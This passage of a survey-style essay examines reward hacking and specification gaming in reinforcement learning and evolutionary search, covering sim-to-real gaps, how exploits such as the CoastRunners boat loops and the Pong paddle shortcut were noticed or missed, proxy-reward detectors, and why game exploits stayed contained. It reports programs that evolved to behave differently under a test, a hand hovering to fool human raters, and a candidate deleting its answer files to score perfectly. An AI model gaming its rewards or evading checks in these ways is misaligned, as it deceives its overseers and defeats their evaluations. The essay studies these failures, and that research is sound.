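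*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), about a motorised cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, notes that the known mathematical limits on the gap between simulation and reality under randomisation all assume a finite number of actions. Most robot motors accept any value within a range, so the limits don't cover them.

*Crossing The Gap* (2020) argues that reports of the best-known successes understate the engineering involved, including tuning the simulator for each task. This matters for claims that a policy worked on a real robot without any real-world training. If the engineers chose the simulator's parameter ranges after watching earlier policies fail on the same robot, the simulator already contained information from the real world.

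### Transfer results from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, robots trained in simulation did much better in the real world when the simulated images were more realistic. *RoboRender* (2026) describes a system that turns simulated scenes into realistic video for training. Robots trained this way succeeded in 71 percent of real trials, compared with about 20 percent after ordinary visual randomisation and 10 percent after plain simulation. The other two methods never succeeded on tasks that involved opening something.

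*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares five things engineers can vary. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the lighting, background or table clutter, and varying all five worked best.

*AffordSim* (2026) tests how widely to vary the positions of objects. The real task was to put a banana on a plate, with positions varying within a 10-centimetre window. These are the results for Pi 0.5, a large pretrained robot model:

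| Range of positions in training | Simulated demonstrations | Successes in 10 real trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 4 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 |

Using a wider range than the real task needs seems to help, up to a point. But the drop at the end is a single trial, and the wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data.

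Engineers can also use a simulator to test policies trained elsewhere. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two policies for a humanoid robot. The one trained on real data succeeded in 31 percent of simulated trials and 40 percent of real ones. The one trained on simulated data succeeded in 39 percent and 35 percent, respectively. The simulator's estimates were off by only 9 and 4 percentage points, but they put the two policies in the wrong order, as in the formal definition of an exploitable simulator. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they show how a simulator can give fairly accurate estimates and still rank policies incorrectly.

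Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking for this by correlating simulated and real scores across many policies. If the correlation is low, improvements in the simulator may not carry over to the real robot, and engineers have to try most changes on it. Simulator errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues found contact faults that threw objects out of baskets, which the benchmark counted as the robot's failures.

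Even when a simulator ranks policies correctly by score, the scores can hide important differences between them. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) warns that two walking policies with similar simulated rewards may fall at different rates on physical robots.

Simulated data can be useful despite these gaps. *Physical AI* describes a project that added it to real demonstrations and raised average success on six real tasks from 45 to 83 percent. But that project, like *AffordSim* and *Zero-HLM*, trained robots on demonstrations, not by trial and error. Learning to copy demonstrations doesn't involve searching the simulator for errors that increase reward, so these results are better evidence about the reality gap than about how often exploits carry over to the real world.

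### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

Researchers can exploit a simulator too, by using methods that would be impossible outside it. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that researchers in their field often confuse two aims. One is to solve a particular simulator, for example to find the strongest Go player. The other is to use a simulator as a stand-in for a real setting, to find out which algorithms would suit an agent that has to learn while it works, perhaps running a water treatment plant.

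For the first aim, researchers can fairly run many copies of the simulator at once, return to any earlier state and discard runs that went badly. None of this is possible with a water treatment plant. Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of PQN, an algorithm known for its speed, which uses up to 1,024 copies of a game. When they cut the number from 128 to 1 in a small game, PQN learned much more slowly. They also criticise the usual way of reporting results, which is to pause learning and test the policy without its exploratory actions. This leaves out the effect of mistakes the agent makes while learning, although the difference was modest in their own two comparisons.

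Their evidence consists of examples and small experiments, so it shows that the confusion happens but not how common it is. They treat the transfer of finished policies to robots as a separate case, because everyone involved knows that the simulator represents a real machine. Their distinction is still useful for judging exploits. Using the blinking bug in Q*bert is a good way to get a high score in that game, but the score is poor evidence that the same algorithm would do well at a task without the bug.

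Exploits can also occur when training uses real hardware instead of a simulator. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolution to configure a real circuit board. They wanted a circuit that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. The best one got a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was not steady. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, so it would probably have failed in a room without them.

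### When a failed transfer causes damage

Many exploits would simply stop working on a real machine. The robot that hooked its legs together would just lie on the floor.

The danger is greater when a simulator leaves out a harmful effect. Feldt's aircraft-brake simulator, for example, registered no stress in landings that would have destroyed a real aircraft. The rapid twitching that drove Sims's swimming creatures would be less dangerous. A real robot would get little speed from it, but the constant reversals could overheat its motors and wear out its gears.

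A simulator may also leave out the damage that falls cause. The policies that fell in all of Singh's tests did no damage, because a reset put the simulated robot back on its feet. Singh's model of ANYmal D weighs 57 kilograms, and a real robot of that weight could break one of its legs or injure someone nearby if it fell. Aljalbout and colleagues warn in general terms that policies which exploit simulator errors can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby.

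Engineers limit the damage in several ways. During training, they often subtract reward for large commands and sudden changes, so twitching also earns less reward. They can run the robot slowly at first and set up virtual walls that it may not cross. The motor electronics usually cap the current and voltage as well.

These protections can widen the reality gap because simulators often leave them out. A policy trained without virtual walls may not respond sensibly when one stops the robot's arm. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore advise engineers to run the same control software in the simulator as on the robot, including its safety checks.

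## Why many exploits were cheap to notice, and which were missed

Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat for a minute could see that it was not racing. Many exploits in games and simulators came to light this way. They were easy to notice because people could watch the behaviour, knew what proper play looks like, had human scores for comparison, could rerun an episode exactly, and didn't have to wait long for an episode to end. But each of these checks has gaps, and some faults stayed hidden for years.

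### Watching the agent

Someone has to watch what the agent does, because a graph of reward rises in the same way whether the agent is getting better at the task or at exploiting a bug. The StarCraft II team mistook rising reward for progress until they watched the battles. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to visualise their simulated solutions regularly.

Spotting exploits by eye works best when the viewer already knows what a good result looks like. Most people know what a boat race is, and someone with no training in optics can reject a lens more than 20 metres thick. One evolutionary search included such a lens in a design that beat the supposed best solutions by a factor of two.

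Proposed layouts of underground rock are harder to judge. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the geology beneath a site from the echoes of controlled explosions. The experimenters were delighted when the search found layouts that scored very highly on a standard geological criterion, but they had only that score to go on until an expert looked at the layouts. They were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and the expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

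Some exploits produce output that looks right to everyone. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, an image program that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. A map holds far less detail than a photograph, so the rebuilt photographs should have lost some. But one of them reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof perfectly, although the map showed plain grey there. The program had learned to hide the details in the map as noise too faint for people to see. The maps looked fine, and the trick was noticeable only because the rebuilt photographs were more detailed than the visible maps allowed. CycleGAN is not a reinforcement-learning agent, but the case shows the limits of inspection by eye.

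### Comparing scores

A very high score can prompt someone to investigate. One learning program scored nearly a million points in Q*bert, where the best earlier score for such a program was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The new score clearly needed an explanation, especially as the game's own counter only goes up to 99,999.

The CoastRunners exploit would have been hard to notice from the score alone, because 20 percent above human players is roughly what a researcher would hope for from a good racing agent. Other loops score so little that, in a table of results, the agent just looks like a weak player. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that kept repeating a route for small rewards when they could have earned more.

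Unusually slow learning can also be a clue to a bug. Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, the search still succeeded but took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was not working. The controller was bending the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. Checking only whether the arm reached its target would have missed the bug. The team could tell that learning was slow only because they had run the task before.

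Some suspicious results turn out to be legitimate. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a solution to a standard logic problem that used fewer rules than seemed possible. They suspected an exploit and tested the rules on every possible input, but the rules were right every time. The solution needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Nobody could test an Atari agent in every possible situation.

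### Replays and short episodes

An unmodified Atari emulator is completely predictable, so researchers can rerun an exploit as often as they like, slow it down, or change one thing and see whether it still works. This is very useful for studying an exploit that someone has already spotted, but it doesn't guarantee an explanation. The Freiburg team, for example, never found out why the platforms in Q*bert blink. Researchers can also still miss exploits in episodes they don't think to replay.

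Rare exploits are easy to miss. Suppose an agent uses an exploit in 5 percent of its episodes. Someone who watches ten episodes has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it. To get that chance below 5 percent, they would have to watch 59 episodes. That takes about five hours if each episode lasts five minutes, which is tedious but possible. If each episode lasted a day, it would take about two months.

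A short test can also miss a fault. The evolved circuit that turned into a radio receiver scored highly because the fitness function sampled its signal for only 2 milliseconds (50 cycles at the target frequency), and the radio signals it picked up were steady enough to pass for that long.

Repeating exactly the same test also has a drawback, because programs can evolve to behave differently during it. Charles Ofria found this when he tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

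Ofria made the inputs random, like those in the main environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. He could detect the test's failure only because he also knew how fast the programs copied themselves outside it.

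### A hand in front of the camera

In the cases so far, people watched the behaviour but their opinion of it did not affect the reward. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues tried the opposite in 2017. They trained agents on human judgements instead of a hand-written reward:

1. The agent starts by acting at random.
2. From time to time, a person sees two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one that is closer to the goal.
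3. The program works out a reward function that fits the person's choices.
4. The agent trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats.

In one task, a simulated robot hand hovered between the object and the camera instead of grasping the object. People saw a flat image from a single angle, in which a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

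People chose clips that looked like a grasp, hovering in the right place was easier than grasping, and training made the preferred behaviour more common. Dharna and colleagues describe this as the model learning to "deceptively shape what that person sees", which suggests more than the experiment requires, because the agent did not need any idea that someone was watching.

Still, this kind of exploit is worse than the boat's in one respect, because the hand was trained on viewers' judgments and their approval was therefore no longer good evidence that it could grasp anything. A person watching the boat had an independent check, since the boat was trained on points. For the hand, footage from a second camera would have been better evidence than the viewers' approval, provided the footage played no part in the reward.

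### Right moves for the wrong reason

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn, within a single lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers were surprised to find that some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Anyone watching would have seen it eat the food and leave the poison, as intended. The researchers discovered the trick by analysing the networks themselves, and removed it by shuffling the order of the objects.

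A similar shortcut in the Atari game Pong went unidentified for much longer. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. The Atari benchmark dates from 2012, and the learning algorithm DQN became famous for playing its games in 2015. But *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* showed only in 2024 that agents were relying on the opponent's paddle to judge where to move.

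The researchers had built agents whose decisions a person can read as a tree of rules. In Pong, the rules depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, possibly because the ball flickers on an Atari screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide. To test whether the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing as before. An agent that followed the ball would have been unaffected.

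Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the opponent's behaviour instead. Their program read the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, the program kept resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stood still until the agent had returned the ball. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moved lowered agents' scores, although neither change makes the ball harder to hit.

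The team made similar changes to other games, most of them meant to make the game easier. One change stops all the traffic in Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a road. They tested six standard algorithms on 15 games, with one change to each game. The most robust algorithm, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the games, and the others did worse. About 130 people each practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played one of the original games followed by its changed version. Average human scores went up in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong.

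Watching the agents play had not revealed the Pong shortcut, and neither had importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would expect for a competent player.

A drop in score doesn't prove that an agent was using a shortcut. A network may fail on an altered screen because it has never seen one like it, even if only a colour has changed. The Pong case is convincing because the readable rules and the altered games both suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. For most of the other games, the main evidence is the drop itself, and its cause is less clear.

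The Pong shortcut is not an exploit in the full sense either, because the agent really does win and fails only if the opponent changes. That is probably also why the shortcut lasted so long. As long as researchers trained and tested agents on the same version of Pong, it did not hurt the agent's performance, and no check on the score or the play could have found it.

### Larger agents and sudden drops

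A fault can also go unnoticed because no agent is good enough to exploit it yet, as with the NetHack success check that accepted a hallucinated Oracle. In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested more systematically what happens as agents become more capable. They trained agents on a proxy reward and separately measured a "true" reward, which the agents never received. They used nine proxies in four environments:

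- a traffic simulator, in which agents control some of the cars on a motorway
- a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, in which the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the restrictions each day
- a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, to whom the agent gives insulin
- the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane.

The researchers varied the number of weights in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Since the researchers designed all nine proxies to be flawed, these figures don't measure how often real rewards fail this way. The networks were also tiny by the standards of 2026, so the sizes at which the drops occurred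 are a poor guide to current systems.

The clearest case is a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward depended on average journey time, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. In an invented example, 20 cars all travel at 18 metres per second if the car merges. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second, so the average speed rises to 19 even though the stopped car never arrives.

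Anyone watching the simulation would notice the stopped car. The problem in the epidemic simulation would be harder to notice, because larger networks introduced restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would call this the better policy, but the true reward fell because it included a political penalty for restricting people before there were obvious signs of an outbreak.

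Similarly, in the diabetes case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented. Whether this is a failure depends on how much the patient would pay for better health.

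Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, further training with one proxy at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. Some Riverraid agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. Their reward favored long survival and little shooting, so a motionless plane was ideal.

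The designers probably could not have predicted the drops by testing the proxy on earlier agents. Pan and colleagues ran each agent 30 times and measured how closely the proxy and true rewards moved together. The correlation was usually positive, even where larger agents did badly.

They also tried to detect bad agents automatically. The detector had one trusted agent, a fairly small one with acceptable behaviour, and had to judge other agents without access to the true reward. It ran the new agent and regularly compared the probabilities that the two agents gave to each possible action in the same situation. One measure of the difference was the Hellinger distance, which for a finite list of actions is

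H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

Here p and q are the two agents' probabilities for an action, and the sum runs over all actions. H is 0 if the agents agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. A second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is similar. The detector used either the mean or the range of these differences over a run.

The table shows how often each detector scored the problematic agent higher than the acceptable one in a randomly chosen pair. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

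| Task and flaw in the proxy | Agents (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
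| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and the one that did best on the epidemic task was the worst on three of the others, so someone with a new task would not know which to use. The samples are also small. In the top row, seven problematic and three acceptable agents make only 21 pairs, so the gap between 81.0 and 76.2 percent comes from a single pair. One of the researchers labelled the agents by their true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

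A more basic weakness is that the detectors measure how different an agent is from the trusted one, not how bad it is. An agent that found a better way to merge would also act differently.

### Explanations as an aid to repair

People might catch more faults if they had better explanations of what an agent is doing. In a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues, non-experts tried to identify the flaw in a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share who succeeded rose from 57 to 90 percent after they saw altered game screens that would have changed the agent's choice.

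*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test that counts an explanation as useful only if it leads to a better repair. The benchmark, EvalXRL, is still a plan and has no results. It would use a language-model coding agent instead of people to do the repairs, mainly because this is much cheaper and faster.

The researchers would first break an agent on purpose. For example, they might set its discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A reward five steps away would then count for 0.2 percent of its value instead of 95 percent, so the agent would settle for a small treasure nearby and ignore a large one further off. The coding agent would get the faulty agent, its code and one explanation method, and try to fix it. The score is

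(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. If the broken agent earns 20 points, a sound one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 80, the score is 0.75. The researchers would then subtract the score of a coding agent that had no explanation. If that one got the performance up to 70 points, for a score of 0.625, the explanation method would get credit for only 0.125.

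Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, because a true but irrelevant explanation can mislead the coder. The importance maps for Pong make this plausible. The researchers also acknowledge that a method that helps a language model may not help a person, and they suggest a small interview study to compare the two.

Even good results would answer only part of the question, because the coding agent starts from the fact that something is wrong and only has to find out what. With CoastRunners, StarCraft II and Pong, the researchers first had to notice that something needed fixing.

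### What the collections leave out

We can't tell from the two published collections of anecdotes how many exploits went unnoticed. For the 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Of the 26 anecdotes in the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, 16 are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. Both collections also include surprises that were not exploits, such as a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo.

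Neither collection can contain an exploit that everyone missed, so readers can't tell from them what share of exploits researchers noticed. If the two together described 40 exploits, the same 40 would appear whether researchers had missed 10 others and noticed 80 percent of the total, or had missed 4,000 and noticed about 1 percent.

The selection probably also makes exploits seem easier to notice than they were. An exploit gets into a collection only if someone sees the behaviour, understands it, remembers it and thinks it worth telling, and the editors then choose it. A burning boat is easy to notice and retell, but an agent that plays Pong well while following the wrong object makes a less interesting story, and neither collection includes it.

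The number of exploits that people noticed is also uncertain, because many never got into print. Lehman and colleagues give several reasons: scientists consider surprise too subjective for a paper, the exploit usually has nothing to do with the research question, and papers by convention describe only the final, successful experiments. They add that some stories have probably been lost as researchers retired.

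Both teams conclude that surprising behaviour is common. Their collections are good evidence that it occurs in many laboratories and with many algorithms, but they can't show what share of experiments it affects. Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them. This would give a better count of the exploits that people notice, but like the collections, it would miss the exploits that nobody noticed.

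An experiment with planted faults could measure how often reviewers notice exploits. The EA researchers hid a hole in a wall to see whether agents would find it. Others could train agents to use exploits like this, give them to reviewers who don't know about the faults, and count how many of these agents the reviewers report. The test would also need agents that don't use exploits, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by reporting every agent as faulty.

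## Why the exploits did no harm outside the simulator

None of the exploits in games and simulators described so far damaged anything outside the experiment, not even the ones that nobody noticed for years. OpenAI called the CoastRunners boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game". Five conditions kept it harmless:

1. Every action was a move in the game.
2. A reset erased the effects of each episode.
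3. The score controlled nothing outside the experiment.
4. The trick that the agent learned was useless anywhere else.
5. People could inspect the agent and repair the set-up before they put anything to use.

### The five conditions in CoastRunners

The CoastRunners agent could only steer a boat in a game. When the boat caught fire or rammed another one, only numbers in the game's memory changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) contrasts Atari games, where an agent that tries a bad action may lose some score or run into an enemy, with a robot helicopter, which may hit the ground. The protection a simulator gives matters most early in training, when an agent picks its actions more or less at random.

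Taking an action away from an agent doesn't always prevent the action's effect, though. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could no longer open or close on command. They expected the arm only to push a small box clumsily around a table. Instead, an evolutionary search found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open around it, which let the arm carry the box.

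After each race, the game reset and gave the CoastRunners agent an undamaged boat, so damage could not build up over thousands of episodes. Only the changes to the policy carried over.

A reset restores only what its programmers thought to include. Lehman and colleagues also describe a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs. It ran each candidate program and compared its output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. Starting the next candidate afresh would not have brought the files back. The researchers understood what had happened only after they checked the top-scoring programs by hand and saw that they were still broken.

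OpenAI fed the CoastRunners score to a learning algorithm and used it in an internal benchmark. The score didn't set a price or steer a real ship, so an inflated score could mislead only the people who read it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a contrasting example, a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which raise an advertisement's measured popularity further. This measurement determines what the public sees and what the company earns. But the paper says the company would probably notice the problem and replace the system, losing only some revenue in the meantime.

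The boat's trick also depended on one lagoon, three targets and the time they took to reappear, all of which were specific to that game. Dharna and colleagues write that it would be concerning if the boat-racing agents were driving real cars. The main danger would be that a policy trained on pictures of a boat race can't drive a car. However, designers of self-driving cars could repeat the mistake of rewarding something other than getting to the destination.

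Some tricks do work on real machines, where they can be dangerous. Dharna and colleagues describe a project in which researchers trained an agent to control the plasma in a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot gas in place with magnetic coils. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists who ran the reactor, at the Swiss Plasma Center, asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The team removed those coils from the agent's list of actions and retrained it.

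Finally, nobody was waiting to use the CoastRunners agent, so OpenAI had time to watch it, publish a video and think about better rewards. Even if no one had ever noticed the circling, the agent would only have played CoastRunners. With the tokamak, people also inspected the behaviour and repaired the set-up, but only after the controller had run on the reactor.

CoastRunners met all five conditions, so it can't show which were necessary. Cases in which only one condition failed are more informative, and two appear later in this section.

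### What the exploits cost

Exploits wasted computing time. Each of the Freiburg team's Atari runs took 4,000 processor-hours, whether the agent learned to play well or found a glitch. When researchers fix a fault, they usually have to retrain the agent from the start.

The exploits also delayed research. The phantom items in Minecraft apparently ruined one of OpenAI's two attempts at reinforcement learning, and the physicists who worked with William Punch gave up after the second impossible arrangement of carbon atoms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that such faults can take a lot of extra engineering to overcome and often go undetected inside a larger system.

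Misleading benchmark results are harder to contain, because other people use them to choose algorithms. In Q\*bert, the best Freiburg policy averaged about 11 times the previous record. Suppose that the same algorithm had exactly equalled the record in the seven other games the team tested. Its average over the eight games would then be

(7 × 1 + 11) / 8 = 2.25

times the record, although it had improved on only one game, and there by means of a bug. The median would still be 1, which is one reason to report medians.

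CoastRunners could have misled OpenAI in a similar way. A racing-game benchmark that ranks agents by score would place an agent that learned to finish the race below one that circled in the lagoon. Anyone who used that ranking to pick an algorithm for a real navigation task would have picked the wrong one. The score therefore had some influence outside the game, because scores affect what researchers do next.

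### A closed setting or a weak agent

An agent may stay inside a game because the setting offers no way out, or because the agent isn't good enough to find one. In the second case, the containment can disappear when somebody trains a better agent. One way to tell which case applies is to give the same controls to a much more capable player and see whether it finds a way out.

Cowan's *Speedrunners make Super Mario World reprogram itself to play Pong, Snake* describes how human players who compete to finish games as fast as possible used a glitch in 2014 to write new programs into Super Mario World while it was running. These included playable versions of Pong and Snake. All the players' input came from eight emulated game controllers.

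Every one of those inputs to Super Mario World was a move in the game, so restricting an agent to game moves is only as secure as the game's own code. An agent that could do the same could presumably write any score into the memory from which the wrapper calculates the reward. Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent in a sandboxed simulator can't affect the specification of its task, whereas one in the real world may be able to, because a physical computer has to store the reward function. The claim about simulators is usually true, but Super Mario World suggests that it depends on the absence of bugs. The new programs still ran inside the emulated console, and reaching the computer itself would take a further bug in the emulator.

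None of the game-playing agents in the earlier sections did anything like this. Random exploration will hardly ever find a long, exact sequence of moves that earns no points along the way, and the same is true of glitches deep in an Atari game. People found the Super Mario World glitch because they knew how the game stores its data in memory.

The agents received a picture or a list of numbers and had no representation of anything beyond it, such as an emulator, a computer or a researcher, so the fact that they stayed inside their games is poor evidence of how a more capable agent would treat the same limits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that agents are more likely to find a workable exploit as they become more complex and have more strategies available. The NetHack agents that learned to hallucinate the Oracle fit this pattern.

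It would be a mistake, however, to conclude that an agent has to understand its surroundings before it can affect them.

### A move that crashed the other player

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board with no edges. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One student evolved a neural network that read the board and gave the coordinates of its next move.

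According to Lehman and colleagues, the network produced each coordinate with an exponential function, which let it cover a very wide range. An input of 3 gives a coordinate of about 20, and an input of 9 gives about 8,100. The networks evolved to open with an extremely distant move, which won many games. The opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

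If an opponent stored the board as a square grid with one byte per position, a move 8,100 squares away in both directions would need a grid of 8,100 × 8,100, or about 66 million bytes. That was more memory than most personal computers had in 1997. An opponent that stored only a list of the occupied squares would have needed one more entry.

The move was legal because the board had no edges, but it made the other players' programs run out of memory, an effect outside the rules of tic-tac-toe. The effect stayed inside the experiment. The students could restart the programs, and the only result was a wrong answer about who played best. On a computer that was also doing other work, running out of memory could have disrupted that work too.

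The network had no representation of memory or of a computer. Networks that made faraway moves won, so evolution kept them. The program's lack of knowledge therefore did not contain it. It did no damage because it could reach only some student programs.

### The circuit that became a radio

The evolved circuit mentioned earlier, which picked up radio signals, did not involve a simulator. Bird and Layzell reported it in 2002 in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, but he left out the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

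The circuits ran on a board with ten transistors and a grid of switches that determined how they were connected. Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, put the number of switches at about 1,500. A computer tested each design as follows:

1. It set every switch on or off, which took less than a millisecond.
2. It waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle.
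3. It measured the circuit's output 20 times, at intervals of 100 microseconds, for a total of 2 milliseconds.
4. It calculated a fitness score, which the evolutionary search used to choose the parents of the next designs.

The fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the signal's average strength and f is its average frequency. The lowest and highest of the 20 measured frequencies are f_min and f_max, and f_target is 25,000 cycles per second. The constant k converts frequencies to volts, so that the target corresponds to 3. A perfectly steady signal at the target therefore scores 3 points plus its strength. A signal with the right average that varies between 20,000 and 30,000 scores only 2 points for frequency.

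If the average frequency was 60 cycles per second or less, the circuit earned only *a*, the reward for strength. Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. He then added the strength reward so that any output, even noise, would earn something.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with a strength of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope, which plots a signal over time, showed an output of only 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These were the circuits that had become radios. The signals they picked up from nearby PCs only had to stay steady for 2 milliseconds to earn a high score.

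The reward for strength probably started this, because it favoured amplifiers, but it can't have added much to the final score. If the computer measured strength in volts, 50 millivolts added only 0.05 points, so nearly all the rest must have come from the frequency of the borrowed signal.

The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit very sensitive. The researchers confirmed this by bringing a hand close to the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed. Bird and Layzell don't report switching off the PCs, which would have been a more direct test of where the signals came from.

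A longer measurement would have exposed the trick, but it would also have slowed testing. At roughly 8 milliseconds per design, the board could test about 125 designs a second. Measuring each one for a full second would have cut that to about one a second.

The researchers had anticipated signals from the electrical wiring, but not from the computers. They set the limit at 60 cycles per second to avoid rewarding a circuit for picking up the 50-cycle hum of British mains electricity.

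Other circuits on the board also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Others stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. One of these worked again after the computer reloaded the design, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. Unlike reloading a saved game, reloading a physical circuit does not guarantee the same starting state.

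Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution can exploit any physical characteristic that influences a circuit's behaviour. They add that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences to include. When they simulated one of the successful oscillators, it didn't oscillate. This supports the idea that the simulated setting contains the agent, because a simulated circuit can't receive a signal that nobody put into the simulation. But a simulation also runs on a real computer, and the tic-tac-toe players show that a move inside one program can use up another program's memory.

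The radio did no damage because it only received signals and its output went to measuring equipment. It shows that outside influences can affect an experiment its designers considered closed, and that a search can find solutions that use those influences without any information about their source.

### When a crude score is good enough

Researchers can reasonably let an agent maximise a crude score in a closed world and see what happens. Paul Christiano gives a general form of this argument in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can retrain it on new data before anything irreversible happens.

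Christiano also puts this in mathematical terms. Let ρ (rho) be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always did what people wanted, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T

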